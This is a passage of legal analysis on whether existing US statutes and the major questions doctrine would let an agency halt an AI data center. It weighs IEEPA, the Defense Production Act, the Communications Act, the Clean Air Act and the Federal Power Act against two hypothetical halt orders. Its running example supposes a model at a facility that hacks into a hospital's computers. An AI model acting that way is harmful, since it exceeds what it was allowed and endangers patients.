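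Gorsuch adds that mistakes in the government's favor are hard to undo. A person can dismiss an agent who goes too far, but if a court wrongly decides that Congress has given the President a power, Congress must pass a new statute to take it back. If the President vetoes that statute, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto. He doubts that any President would willingly give up a large power.

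On this view, the doctrine is weighted against agencies by design. An agency claiming a major power loses if real doubt remains, even when the statute more likely than not grants that power.

### Barrett's justification

In her *Nebraska* concurrence, Justice Barrett defends the major questions doctrine as a description of how sensible people read instructions. She does not think judges should abandon the most natural reading of a statute to protect a constitutional value. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?* quotes her main example, in which a parent going away for the weekend hands the babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel.

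Barrett thinks most people would say that the babysitter went too far, although the trip was certainly fun. They would expect a parent who had such a trip in mind to say more. Similarly, a reader who knows that the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress would expect Congress to make the largest policy decisions itself. An agency that claims a huge power under a vague phrase is therefore probably misreading the statute, and a judge can reject the claim without any special rule.

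Gorsuch replies that the example works only because the babysitter is an agent. If one parent had said the same words to the other before going away, the trip might have been acceptable. He thinks that what Barrett calls common sense includes a rule about delegated power. He also thinks common sense would have led to the opposite result in several of the cases, since anyone reading the FDA's statute would have thought nicotine was a drug.

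Barrett answers that she never claimed common sense could explain every case by itself. In her view, a statute's context includes the Constitution and the rest of the law, and an interpreter who considers them is still looking for what the statute means. The tobacco case partly supports her, because the Court relied heavily on the other statutes Congress had passed about cigarettes. But in his article *Biden v. Nebraska*, Shugerman (2023) says Gorsuch's account describes what the Court does more accurately, and he calls Barrett's "pseudo-textualism".

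### Where the two accounts differ

Barrett's and Gorsuch's approaches would give different results if the most natural reading of a statute granted a major power but no provision stated it expressly. Suppose the parent had never mentioned a trip, but had shown the babysitter where the suitcases were and told her there was $2,000 for the weekend's entertainment. Barrett thinks these details could be enough to justify the trip. Under a strict version of Gorsuch's rule, the babysitter would still need words that permitted it.

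Congress might leave similar clues by providing money that an agency could spend only by using the disputed power, or by writing a neighboring section that makes no sense unless the power exists. Barrett could treat such evidence as decisive, but Gorsuch would ask why Congress had not granted the power explicitly.

The difference may be small in practice. Gorsuch also gives weight to an agency's long use of a power, and Barrett writes that the two of them may disagree only about how clear a statute must be. They voted the same way in the tariff case and in all four cases in the table that they both heard. A lawyer defending an agency would still prefer Barrett's version, because it lets the agency win on context.

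### Does the doctrine depart from the text?

Justice Kagan has been the doctrine's leading critic on the Court. In her *West Virginia* dissent, she wrote that doctrines like this one appear as "get-out-of-text-free cards" when ordinary reading would frustrate the majority's broader goals. Congress had told the EPA to find the best system of emission reduction without limiting the kinds of system it could choose. She thought Congress used broad words on purpose, because its members often know too little about a subject to regulate it well and cannot predict how circumstances will change. A court that insists on specific words prevents Congress from delegating in this way.

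Kagan accepts the results of most of the cases before 2021 but explains them differently. In her view, a judge could reject the agencies' readings by ordinary methods of statutory interpretation, because the agencies had strayed from their usual work and their readings conflicted with other parts of the law. She did not think the EPA had done either when it regulated pollution from power plants.

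Roberts replied that the Court had already said in the tobacco decision that, in extraordinary cases, a court should hesitate before accepting a reading it would ordinarily uphold. Barrett answered that a word taken out of context is not a better guide to what Congress enacted. Gorsuch pointed to history, citing the English case *Kirk v. Nowill* (1786). Parliament had given a company of knife makers broad power to regulate its members, and the company passed a bylaw allowing its officials to search workshops for poor work. The officials seized some forks, and Lord Mansfield ruled for the owner because Parliament had not expressly given the company the extraordinary power to confiscate property.

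Much of Gorsuch's evidence concerns companies, towns and private agents rather than federal agencies, but some of it does involve an agency. In 1897, the Supreme Court denied that the Interstate Commerce Commission, an early federal agency, could set railroad rates, reasoning that Congress would have granted such an important power clearly and directly. Gorsuch thinks this tradition received less attention during the Chevron years. The history is a good answer to the charge that the doctrine is new, but a weaker one to Kagan's complaint that judges are ignoring words Congress chose for their breadth.

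Gorsuch's stronger reply to that complaint is that Congress can more easily correct a court that reads a statute too narrowly than one that reads it too broadly, because taking a power back usually means overcoming the veto of a President who wants to keep it. Congress gave the commission power over railroad rates in 1906 and gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, nine years after the ruling in each case. But nine years is a long time if the danger is serious, and Congress may never act. The doctrine therefore reduces the risk that an agency will seize a power Congress withheld, while making it more likely that nobody in the federal government will be able to use a power when it is needed.

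### How large is major?

Many scholars complain that the Court has never said how large a question must be to count as major. The sums in the cases range from unspecified billions of dollars to $430 billion, and there is no reason to think the smallest is the minimum. A Cato Institute article, also titled *West Virginia v. EPA*, criticizes Roberts for asking whether the question was major before analyzing the statute in much depth, and for giving lower courts little guidance. Without a threshold, two judges can disagree about which test applies to the same program. Opponents may also be able to make a policy look more major by fighting over it loudly.

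It is unclear whether a court should measure a rule's practical effects or the power the agency's reading of the statute would give it. The EPA's plan for coal never took effect because the Court suspended it in 2016. Kagan noted that the power industry met the plan's emissions target anyway, as market conditions pushed companies away from coal, so the plan may have required little that wouldn't have happened without it. The majority was concerned with what the EPA's reading would allow the agency to do next.

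One reply is that judges apply standards without numbers every day, such as what is "reasonable," and that the cases in the table are large by almost any measure. The doctrine also may not need a threshold. If Barrett is right, the importance of a power is one part of the context, and a reader should expect clearer words as the power grows. Gorsuch quotes a similar principle from *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), an English case about the seizure of a writer's papers, in which the judge wanted clearer law for more exorbitant powers. Kagan accepted something similar in a 2025 case about the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle to follow. She wrote for the Court that Congress must provide more guidance when an agency's action will affect the whole economy.

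A sliding scale avoids an arbitrary line, but it does not help an agency predict how a judge will rule. The agency also cannot secure its claim of authority by promising restraint. A limit on its power is more convincing if Congress wrote it. In *Utility Air*, the statute required permits from sources that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The EPA considered this unworkable for greenhouse gases and raised the figure to as much as 100,000 tons. The Court held that an agency may not rewrite the numbers in a statute to make its own reading tolerable.

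## Would a court treat a halt order as a major question?

Order A, the 60-day halt at one facility, would be much easier for the Secretary to defend than Order B, the open-ended halt for every facility above a threshold. But both orders depend on reading "such measures as are necessary" to include shutdowns. The operator in Order A will ask the court to consider how much power that reading gives the Secretary, who will want the court to focus on the order itself.

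### What each order would cost

Courts have no standard way to measure the economic significance of a government action. Lam (2024), in *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine*, sorted the economic facts in the cases and found that judges considered the number of people or companies affected, compliance costs, and the money at stake in an industry or the whole economy. She also cites a 2017 dissent by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, who added congressional and public attention to these factors but acknowledged that there was no bright line.

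A halt costs a data center's owner money mainly because expensive equipment loses value while earning nothing. If, in round numbers, the facility in Order A cost $50 billion and its equipment will be worthless after five years, it loses $10 billion in value a year, or about $27 million a day. A 60-day halt therefore wastes about $1.6 billion. The operator would prefer to count lost sales, which would come to about $3.3 billion over the same 60 days if the facility brings in $20 billion a year.

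These sums are small beside most of those in the Supreme Court's cases. Order A would have to cost more than $800 million a day to reach the nearly $50 billion in the eviction case. The operator could point to *West Virginia*, where the Court mentioned only "billions of dollars in compliance costs", and to Justice Gorsuch's view that a power is major if it requires billions of dollars in private spending. But the power plant rule in *Michigan v. EPA* cost $9.6 billion a year, and the Court decided that case without applying the major questions doctrine. A judge is unlikely to call $1.6 billion vast, or even $3.2 billion if the facility cost $100 billion.

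Under Order B, if the facilities above the threshold total 10 gigawatts and cost the same per gigawatt, their owners lose about $100 billion in value a year. The total loss passes the amount at stake in the eviction case after six months and the $430 billion in the student loan case after a little more than four years. If the threshold covers 20 gigawatts, the loss reaches those amounts in half the time. These figures exclude losses to customers and to companies with half-finished buildings they may never be allowed to use.

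The missing end date also weakens the Secretary's case, because the Secretary cannot give the court a maximum cost. In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts contrasted the President's unlimited tariffs with those Congress had authorized elsewhere, one of which could not exceed 15 percent or last more than 150 days. He also used against the government the projections it had cited, that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support international agreements worth $15 trillion, and concluded that these stakes dwarfed those of the earlier cases. If a Secretary defends Order B by saying that it will save the country from catastrophe, a court could likewise treat that claim as evidence that the order raises a major question.

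### Can a cheap order be major?

Lam asks whether a policy can be major for political reasons alone. Gorsuch seems to think it can, since he lists great political significance as an alternative to affecting a significant part of the economy or requiring billions in private spending. This could matter for Order A, because a halt at one well-known facility might be front-page news for all 60 days.

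The operator could quote the government's own argument in a lawsuit against xAI, an AI company. In April 2026, the NAACP and two environmental groups sued the company over 57 gas turbines that they said it was running without permits to power its Colossus 2 data center. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that cutting power to infrastructure the military relied on would threaten national security, according to an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring on Mondaq. The operator would then argue that if stopping one facility can endanger the country, Congress is unlikely to have delegated that decision through a phrase about "measures".

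The Secretary can answer that the department was discussing a particular site that had military customers. The filing would be much more damaging if the facility in Order A also served the military. Otherwise, it shows only that officials consider AI important, which nobody disputes. In many important industries, an agency can close an individual plant without deciding anything about the industry as a whole.

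Order B's political significance is not in serious doubt. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), written by two former Federal Communications Commission officials before the current arguments over AI, warned that the doctrine could defeat AI rules and that nobody knew which rules would count as major. It mentioned, with heavy irony, the hope that the Court would use the doctrine only against Democratic policies. The tariff case has since weakened that hope, although only three justices relied on the doctrine there.

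### Does the doctrine apply to an order against one company?

Most major questions cases concerned rules or nationwide programs. Phillips and Baumann (2024) argue in *The Major Questions Doctrine's Domain* that the doctrine doesn't apply when the Securities and Exchange Commission brings an enforcement action in federal court. They see nothing extraordinary in such actions and don't think the doctrine can displace earlier judicial precedent, such as the *Howey* test for what counts as an investment contract.

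Capozzi (2026), in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*, disagrees. Missouri's solicitor general, who has defended the doctrine before, he argues that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to use a major power even when it claims that power in a single case. He points out that agencies often change the law by bringing a case against one company, which gives the public less notice and less chance to object than a rule would.

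Some precedents also support him. The 1897 decision denying the Interstate Commerce Commission power over railroad rates came out of an enforcement proceeding. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the State Department the power to refuse the artist Rockwell Kent a passport over his alleged Communist ties. *Kent* is less useful to a computing company, because the Court read the statute narrowly to protect a citizen's freedom to travel.

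Capozzi has the better argument about halt orders. When the SEC sues, a judge hears the case before the company has to do anything. Under Order A, the operator must stop its machines first and then go to court to restart them. No court has held that the Secretary's statute allows shutdowns, so the Secretary also has no equivalent of *Howey*. And if the major questions doctrine applied only to formal rulemaking, the Secretary could avoid it by replacing Order B with separate copies of Order A. A court would probably accept that an order to one company can raise a major question, though it would still have to decide whether Order A does.

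### The nuclear waste license

The Fifth Circuit's *Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2023) is the operator's most useful example of a court applying the doctrine to a single site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private company, Interim Storage Partners, to store spent reactor fuel in Andrews County, Texas, for 40 years. Texas and a group of landowners and oil and gas interests challenged the license.

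The court first decided the case on the statutes. The Atomic Energy Act let the Commission license the possession of materials found in spent fuel, but only for listed purposes such as research, and the court did not think storage was one of them. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 provided for a permanent federal repository and, until it was ready, for storage at the reactors or at federal sites. The court found the two statutes unambiguous when read together.

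The court also said the Commission would have lost even if the statutes had been ambiguous. It reasoned that nuclear waste disposal had great economic and political significance, as the decades-long fight over a repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, showed, and that Congress had not clearly delegated the decision. The court considered the importance of nuclear waste as a subject, without estimating the cost of the license or how many people it would affect. If a court took the same approach to Order A, it would ask whether the control of advanced AI is a major question, and the Secretary would almost certainly lose on that point.

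Critics thought the court had been careless. Interim Storage Partners (2023) asked the full court to rehear the case, objecting that the panel had taken away a settled function of the Commission without finding the signs of an extraordinary case. Jones, in *The Fifth Circuit’s Nuclear Decision Presents an Opportunity to Resolve Major Confusion*, calls the panel's analysis "two skimpy paragraphs". He cites a nuclear industry brief in which the lawyer Paul Clement argued that the Commission, unlike the EPA in *West Virginia*, had claimed its power for nearly fifty years under a central part of its statute.

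These criticisms help the Commission more than they would help the Secretary, who has no long practice of shutting down facilities. The Secretary could better argue that the Texas license was a national matter in a way that Order A is not. The site could have taken up to 40,000 metric tons of spent fuel, which is 17 to 20 years of waste from all the country's commercial reactors at 2,000 to 2,400 tons a year. Order A would be comparable only if the facility did a large share of the nation's AI computing.

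The decision also has little formal weight. The Supreme Court reversed it in 2025 because the challengers had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, and the Fifth Circuit then dismissed the case, as Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Tosses Texas Nuclear Storage Suit per High Court* (2025) reported. That reason was unrelated to the major questions doctrine, so a judge who finds the Fifth Circuit's reasoning persuasive can still adopt it.

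In 2004, the D.C. Circuit and the Tenth Circuit had both reached the opposite result, accepting that the Commission could license private storage away from reactors. The Fifth Circuit replied that they had assumed this without examining the text. The 2004 rulings show that judges once considered the power ordinary, but they came long before *West Virginia* and so do not reject the doctrine for single-site orders.

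Jones argues that the major questions doctrine has no purpose after *Loper Bright*, because it began as an exception to *Chevron* deference and courts now look for the best reading of the statute in every case. The Secretary should not rely on this argument, because in *Learning Resources* Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine, and the principal dissent argued for exceptions to it.

### Safety work or national AI policy?

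The Secretary's best defense of Order A is that it is ordinary safety work. An inspector who finds a dangerous machine can tell the owner to leave it off until it is fixed. Federal officials close mines and ground aircraft for similar reasons, and nobody thinks they are deciding how much coal the country should mine or how often people should fly. The Secretary would also cite *Biden v. Missouri*, where general statutory language was enough to support the hospital vaccine requirement.

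The operator will answer that Congress expressly gave officials the power to close mines and ground aircraft, and that an AI model is different from a broken machine. Suppose again that a model at the facility broke into a hospital's computers. The Secretary might find that the operator had failed to isolate the model from the internet or had ignored alarms. These are faults at the facility that the operator could correct in 60 days, and other companies would learn from the finding only that they must not make the same mistakes.

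The Secretary might instead find that any model able to break into a hospital is too dangerous to run. That reason would apply to every facility running such a model, so the Secretary would in effect be deciding which models Americans may use, even though Order A halts only one facility. The operator could compare Order A to the vaccine rule in the OSHA case, which the Court thought was aimed at a general danger rather than a workplace one. The Secretary should therefore base Order A on what went wrong at the facility and say what the operator must do to reopen.

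Order B cannot be defended in this way, because it applies to operators who have done nothing wrong. The Secretary might reply that some activities are dangerous above a certain scale however carefully they are done, which may well be true of very large training runs. But someone has to decide how much danger the country should accept in return for better medicine, cheaper software or an advantage over China. In *West Virginia*, the Court thought Congress would have kept a similar decision about coal for itself.

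The Secretary may also argue that the danger is urgent. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes, in a part of the opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He quoted Justice Jackson's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noted that an emergency declared during the Iranian hostage crisis was still in effect more than four decades later.

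### Official disclaimers and pending bills

The operators will look for evidence that the government has denied having such a power, and an obvious source is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which AI developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Federal Register's reprint of the order, adds that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

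The Food and Drug Administration's denials counted in the tobacco case because they concerned its legal power and Congress had legislated against that background. Neither is true of the executive order. The clause limits only what one section of the order authorizes, and another section leaves every agency's legal authority unchanged. The clause also concerns permission to develop or release a model, which is different from stopping a facility after something has gone wrong.

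The clause seems to have come out of a policy dispute. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pressed for it, while others in the discussions wanted the framework to be mandatory. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". A President can choose not to license models without conceding that agencies lack statutory authority to stop one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider the order alongside the administration's decision to make Anthropic, an AI developer, suspend access to a model.

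The EPA's statement is even weaker evidence. At a conference on June 10, 2026, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would not set nationwide environmental requirements for the AI industry, according to the article on Mondaq. He thought states and local communities should decide what practices suit each data center. He was talking about water use and air pollution, and existing environmental duties stayed in force. The statement would matter more if the EPA itself later issued a halt order, because the operator could say the agency had called this a local matter. A court could learn very little from it about a different department with a different statute.

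Congress has not rejected a halt power either. Two bills introduced in September 2026, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, would create a federal AI department. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill would pause advanced AI development until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. Both went to committee. If they lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, after little more than three months, that will hardly be comparable to the repeated rejections the Court relied on in *West Virginia*. The bills also go well beyond Order A. Order B looks much more like the proposed pause, and opponents of the order will ask why members of Congress would introduce such a bill if the Secretary could already do much the same thing.

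The Secretary can reply that legislators often propose a clearer or stronger version of a power that an agency already has. A judge should give such proposals little weight in deciding what an earlier Congress meant. They are better evidence of the question's political importance, and on that point they count heavily against Order B.

### The likely result for each order

A court would very probably treat Order B as a major question. The order is expensive, has no time limit, applies to careful and careless operators alike, and resembles a policy that Congress is now considering. Its cost alone is not decisive, because if the threshold caught only two facilities and the order lasted 30 days, the cost would be close to that of Order A, but the Secretary would still be regulating AI by its scale. The Secretary's position would improve much more if the department had a long record of halting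 whole classes of facilities under the same statute, or if Congress had appropriated money solely for such halts.

Order A is a much closer case, but the doctrine probably wouldn't apply if the Secretary bases the order on faults at the facility. A judge who follows the Fifth Circuit would look at the importance of AI and conclude that it does apply. A judge who considers everything the Secretary could do under the same reading of the statute, and not just a 60-day shutdown, might agree. The Secretary therefore needs a limit that comes from the statute, and can argue that a shutdown is "necessary" only when a particular site poses a serious hazard that nothing milder would remove. That reading would permit Order A but rule out Order B, so the Secretary may have to give up Order B to save Order A.

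Some facts could still make Order A major. The Secretary might renew it every 60 days, issue the same order to the other large operators, or justify it by what the model can do wherever it runs. The facility might also provide much of the country's AI computing. But a history of short shutdowns under the statute would make the order look routine. Lam's table of cases suggests that the statute's age would matter less than this history. The hospital vaccine requirement in *Biden v. Missouri* survived under a statute from 1935, while the student loan plan failed under a statute only 20 years old.

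## Which existing statutes could an agency invoke, and how far would they reach?

The Secretary in the running example has broad statutory language and no history of shutdowns. A real agency would have to work with statutes that Congress wrote for sanctions, war production, telephone lines, smog and power shortages. In October 2026, President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to report within 120 days on the risks of AI and the government's role. Its job includes considering how the government could respond better to AI-related hacks and breaches under existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

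Five statutes come closest to letting an agency halt an AI computing facility. Each lets the government stop or redirect something, so lawyers would argue mostly about whether Congress meant the statute to cover data centers and to allow action because a model is dangerous.

### IEEPA: foreign threats and foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) has the strongest wording of the five statutes. In a declared emergency, the President may "prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of property, and transactions involving it, if a foreign country or one of its nationals has any interest in that property. He may also block property while he investigates, as shown by the text in *Presidential authorities* from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs most American sanctions.

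An emergency declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. Congress added such limits because it found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, Presidents had used emergency powers under an older statute to restrict exports, discourage the hoarding of gold and tax all imports. They have since used IEEPA mainly to freeze the assets of foreign governments, terrorists and drug traffickers, and to forbid Americans to deal with them.

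In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs. A halt order fits the statute's text better, because IEEPA lets the President prohibit the use of property but does not mention tariffs. If hackers working for a foreign government had taken control of a model at the facility in Order A, and a foreign state's investment fund owned most of the building, the President could plausibly claim both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property.

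Most cases would fit the statute less easily. If an American company loses control of its own model, the threat originates in the United States, even if the model later attacks someone abroad. The foreign interest may also be slight, although courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit let the government freeze the assets of an American charity because foreigners stood to benefit from them. But nearly every large company has some foreign shareholders. If one share were enough, the President could close almost any big business by declaring an emergency, and a court would surely want clear congressional authorization for that.

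OFAC's own practice would weaken the government's case here. Under its 50 percent rule, OFAC treats sanctioned owners as having an interest in all of a company's property only if together they hold at least half of the company. A judge interpreting "interest" after *Loper Bright* would notice that the office with the most experience has long required far more than a single share.

IEEPA also does not let the President regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as publications, films and artworks, whatever their format. In 2020, Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban dealings with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the ban, partly because it would have indirectly stopped Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad. Congress passed a statute aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

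An operator that serves foreign customers would argue that its model's answers are exempt as informational materials. The government could reasonably reply that OFAC's regulations have long limited the exemption to material that already exists when the transaction takes place. A finished film qualifies, but a model composes its answer only after the customer asks. A court might find this argument persuasive but would not have to accept it. The exemption is less of an obstacle to stopping a training run, which need not send information across a border.

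The technology supply-chain rules rest on the same statute. In 2019, Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' role in American communications technology and let the Commerce Department prohibit risky transactions. The rules apply to technology and services from suppliers that an adversary, such as China or Russia, owns, controls or can direct. In 2024, the department used them to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

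The department could probably use these rules against a Chinese developer's service that runs in an American data center, or against Chinese networking equipment installed there. It would have more trouble closing the whole building, because it could instead order the operator to remove the equipment. The rules would not cover an American model running on chips from Taiwan, because Taiwan is not on the list of adversaries. A separate statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), governs exports of civilian technology with military uses.

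None of this would support Order B as the Secretary wrote it, because the amount of computing at a facility does not show who owns it or where a threat comes from.

### The Defense Production Act: moving capacity to defense

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the President require companies to fill the government's orders before others. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The act defines "facilities" to include almost any building except farms, churches and homes, so the term clearly includes data centers.

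The government routinely issues priority orders but has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He cites James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, who describes the broad wording as the sort that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

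The best precedents for a halt come from World War II, when Congress gave President Roosevelt an allocation power in nearly the same words. In 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and machinery would move to copper and other metals the military needed. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners no compensation. In *Steuart & Bros. v. Bowles* (1944), the Court upheld an order that barred one fuel dealer, accused of ignoring the rationing rules, from receiving oil for resale for most of a year.

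A government short of advanced chips could follow these examples and order an operator to stop training a commercial model and give the machines to the military. In a major war, it might do so across the industry. This would halt the civilian developer's work but not the facility.

The argument is much weaker if the machines then stand idle, because the government has not allocated them to anyone. The Court in *Steuart* also accepted the order only as a way to protect scarce oil from a wasteful distributor, and said it could not have upheld it as a punishment. The Secretary might answer that Title I lets the President allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and that these could include a ban on running dangerous models. A judge would have to decide whether Congress, in letting the President steer production toward defense, also meant to let him forbid production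 for safety. The allocation power has long gone unused, which would count against the government under the major questions doctrine.

Before using Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would let him act only on a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April.

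Both recent attempts to apply the act to AI developers had other aims. President Biden's 2023 executive order used Title VII, which lets the government demand information, to make developers report on their training runs, model security and safety test results. President Trump has since rescinded the order. Such reports could help an agency assemble the evidence for Order A, but the power to demand them does not include the power to stop a facility.

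In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the military's terms, as Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favored the government if it only wanted to remove those restrictions from the contract. He was more doubtful that it could make Anthropic retrain the model, because the act does not clearly let the government demand a product that a company doesn't make. He expected the major questions doctrine to matter more as a demand moved further from priority access to existing products. An order to stop production altogether would be even further from priority access than an order to retrain a model.

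The act is also temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, and it lapsed in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of H.R. 6500, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Federal funding also runs out on December 11, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to settle its spending bills by then or pass another short extension.

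One provision of the act that does not expire protects companies from liability for damages when they obey an order issued under it. Operators would value this protection, since a halt might force them to break contracts with thousands of customers. The protection would be less certain if a court later decided that the act had never authorized the order.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act: closing wires in wartime

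Of the five statutes, only the Communications Act of 1934 expressly mentions closing a facility, in its section 706 (unrelated to section 706 of the APA). If the President proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he may "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does (Justia, *2010 US Code*, 2010).

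Congress added this power in January 1942. Presidents had been able to take over wire and radio systems during World War I, but that authority had since expired, according to a committee report in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set. Roosevelt (1942) invoked the new provision in an order that March. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania calls section 706 "little used and largely forgotten".

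The government would start with the Communications Act's definition of wire communication, which covers the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, along with incidental facilities and services. A data center that answers users over fiber-optic cable sends writing by wire. In 2010, senators promoting a cybersecurity bill warned that section 706 of the act already gave the President nearly unchecked power over communications networks, and presented their bill as a safer alternative.

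The operator would say that a data center uses wires but exists to compute, and that Congress had in mind telephone and telegraph systems, which carry messages between other people. This objection is strongest for a training run, in which the signals travel mainly between machines in the same building. A court would look for a narrower meaning, because if those signals made the building a facility for wire communication, any office with a network would be one too, and the President could close most of the country's workplaces.

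The need for a war or threat of war is an even greater obstacle. The neighboring subsection on radio also applies in a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", but Congress left those words out of the subsection on wires. A judge would probably infer from the omission that a dangerous model alone does not trigger the power. The judge would be reluctant to contradict a President who had proclaimed a threat of war, but the proclamation would be extraordinary and have diplomatic consequences far beyond one data center.

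In an actual war, the government might well succeed in closing a facility that was serving a model to the enemy. Another problem for Order B is that it defines its targets by computing power, which is unrelated to how much they communicate.

### Section 303 of the Clean Air Act: stopping pollution

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act comes closest to Order A in its procedure. If the EPA has evidence that a source of pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment, it may ask a federal court to stop the emissions at once. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency may issue its own order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the EPA sues before then.

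The agency must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. It has used this power to stop entire operations. In November 1971, during several days of stagnant air in Birmingham, Alabama, it persuaded a judge to order 23 companies to cut back or shut down. In May 2021, it ordered the Limetree Bay refinery in the U.S. Virgin Islands to stop operating after the refinery sprayed nearby homes with oil droplets.

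Some data centers generate their own electricity with gas turbines. If a site's turbines were making neighbors seriously ill, the EPA could order the operator to turn them off under section 303 of the Clean Air Act, and the computing would stop if the site had no other power supply. Neither Loper Bright nor the major questions doctrine would cause much difficulty, because Congress plainly authorized such orders, the EPA knows the subject well, and the statute limits how long an order lasts.

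The agency would still have to prove the danger. The groups suing xAI over its turbines allege that the company lacked permits, but a permit violation does not by itself show imminent harm. A company can also dispute whether the danger is imminent. In 2023, the government sued a Louisiana chemical plant under section 303 over a suspected carcinogen, and the company argued that a cancer risk that builds up over many years does not qualify. The government dropped the case in 2025 before a court settled the question.

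Section 303 also lets the EPA seek "such other action as may be necessary", wording much like that of the Secretary's statute, but here it refers to pollution. The EPA might use this power to make an operator evacuate a building or install a filter, but it could not use it against a model that hacks into hospitals, because software is not an air pollutant on any sensible reading. An operator that replaced its turbines with a grid connection could then restart the same model.

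### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act: keeping the lights on

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act applies in wartime or when the Energy Department finds an electricity emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power plants. The department may then require, without notice or a hearing, temporary connections and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity it thinks will best meet the emergency.

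Almost everything on that list involves supplying electricity. In May 2025, the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, days before it was due to close, and kept renewing the order into 2026. It also issued orders for other old plants. During a winter storm in January 2026, it let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers, so the statute has already been applied to data centers as suppliers of power.

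Michigan and environmental groups challenged the Campbell orders in the D.C. Circuit. They argued that a retirement planned years in advance is not an emergency, while the department pointed to forecasts of possible shortages. After *Loper Bright*, the judges must decide for themselves what "emergency" means. A broad reading would help the department keep plants running, but it would not help much with halting AI computing facilities, because the department would still need an emergency involving electricity.

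To support a halt, the department would argue that it can require the delivery of power to one place, which in a shortage may mean delivering less to another. Disconnecting a 1-gigawatt data center for an evening could prevent blackouts elsewhere. The argument is reasonable for a halt of a few hours or days. Over a longer period, the department would be deciding which customers deserve electricity, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states. The operator would also be free to run on its own generators.

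### When the model is the danger

Suppose again that a model at the facility in Order A breaks into a hospital's computers. The EPA can stop the turbines if they endanger the neighbors, and the Energy Department can perhaps divert the electricity if the region is short of it. Neither power depends on the break-in, so a facility with a harmless model and heavily polluting generators would be easier to close than one that runs a dangerous model on grid power.

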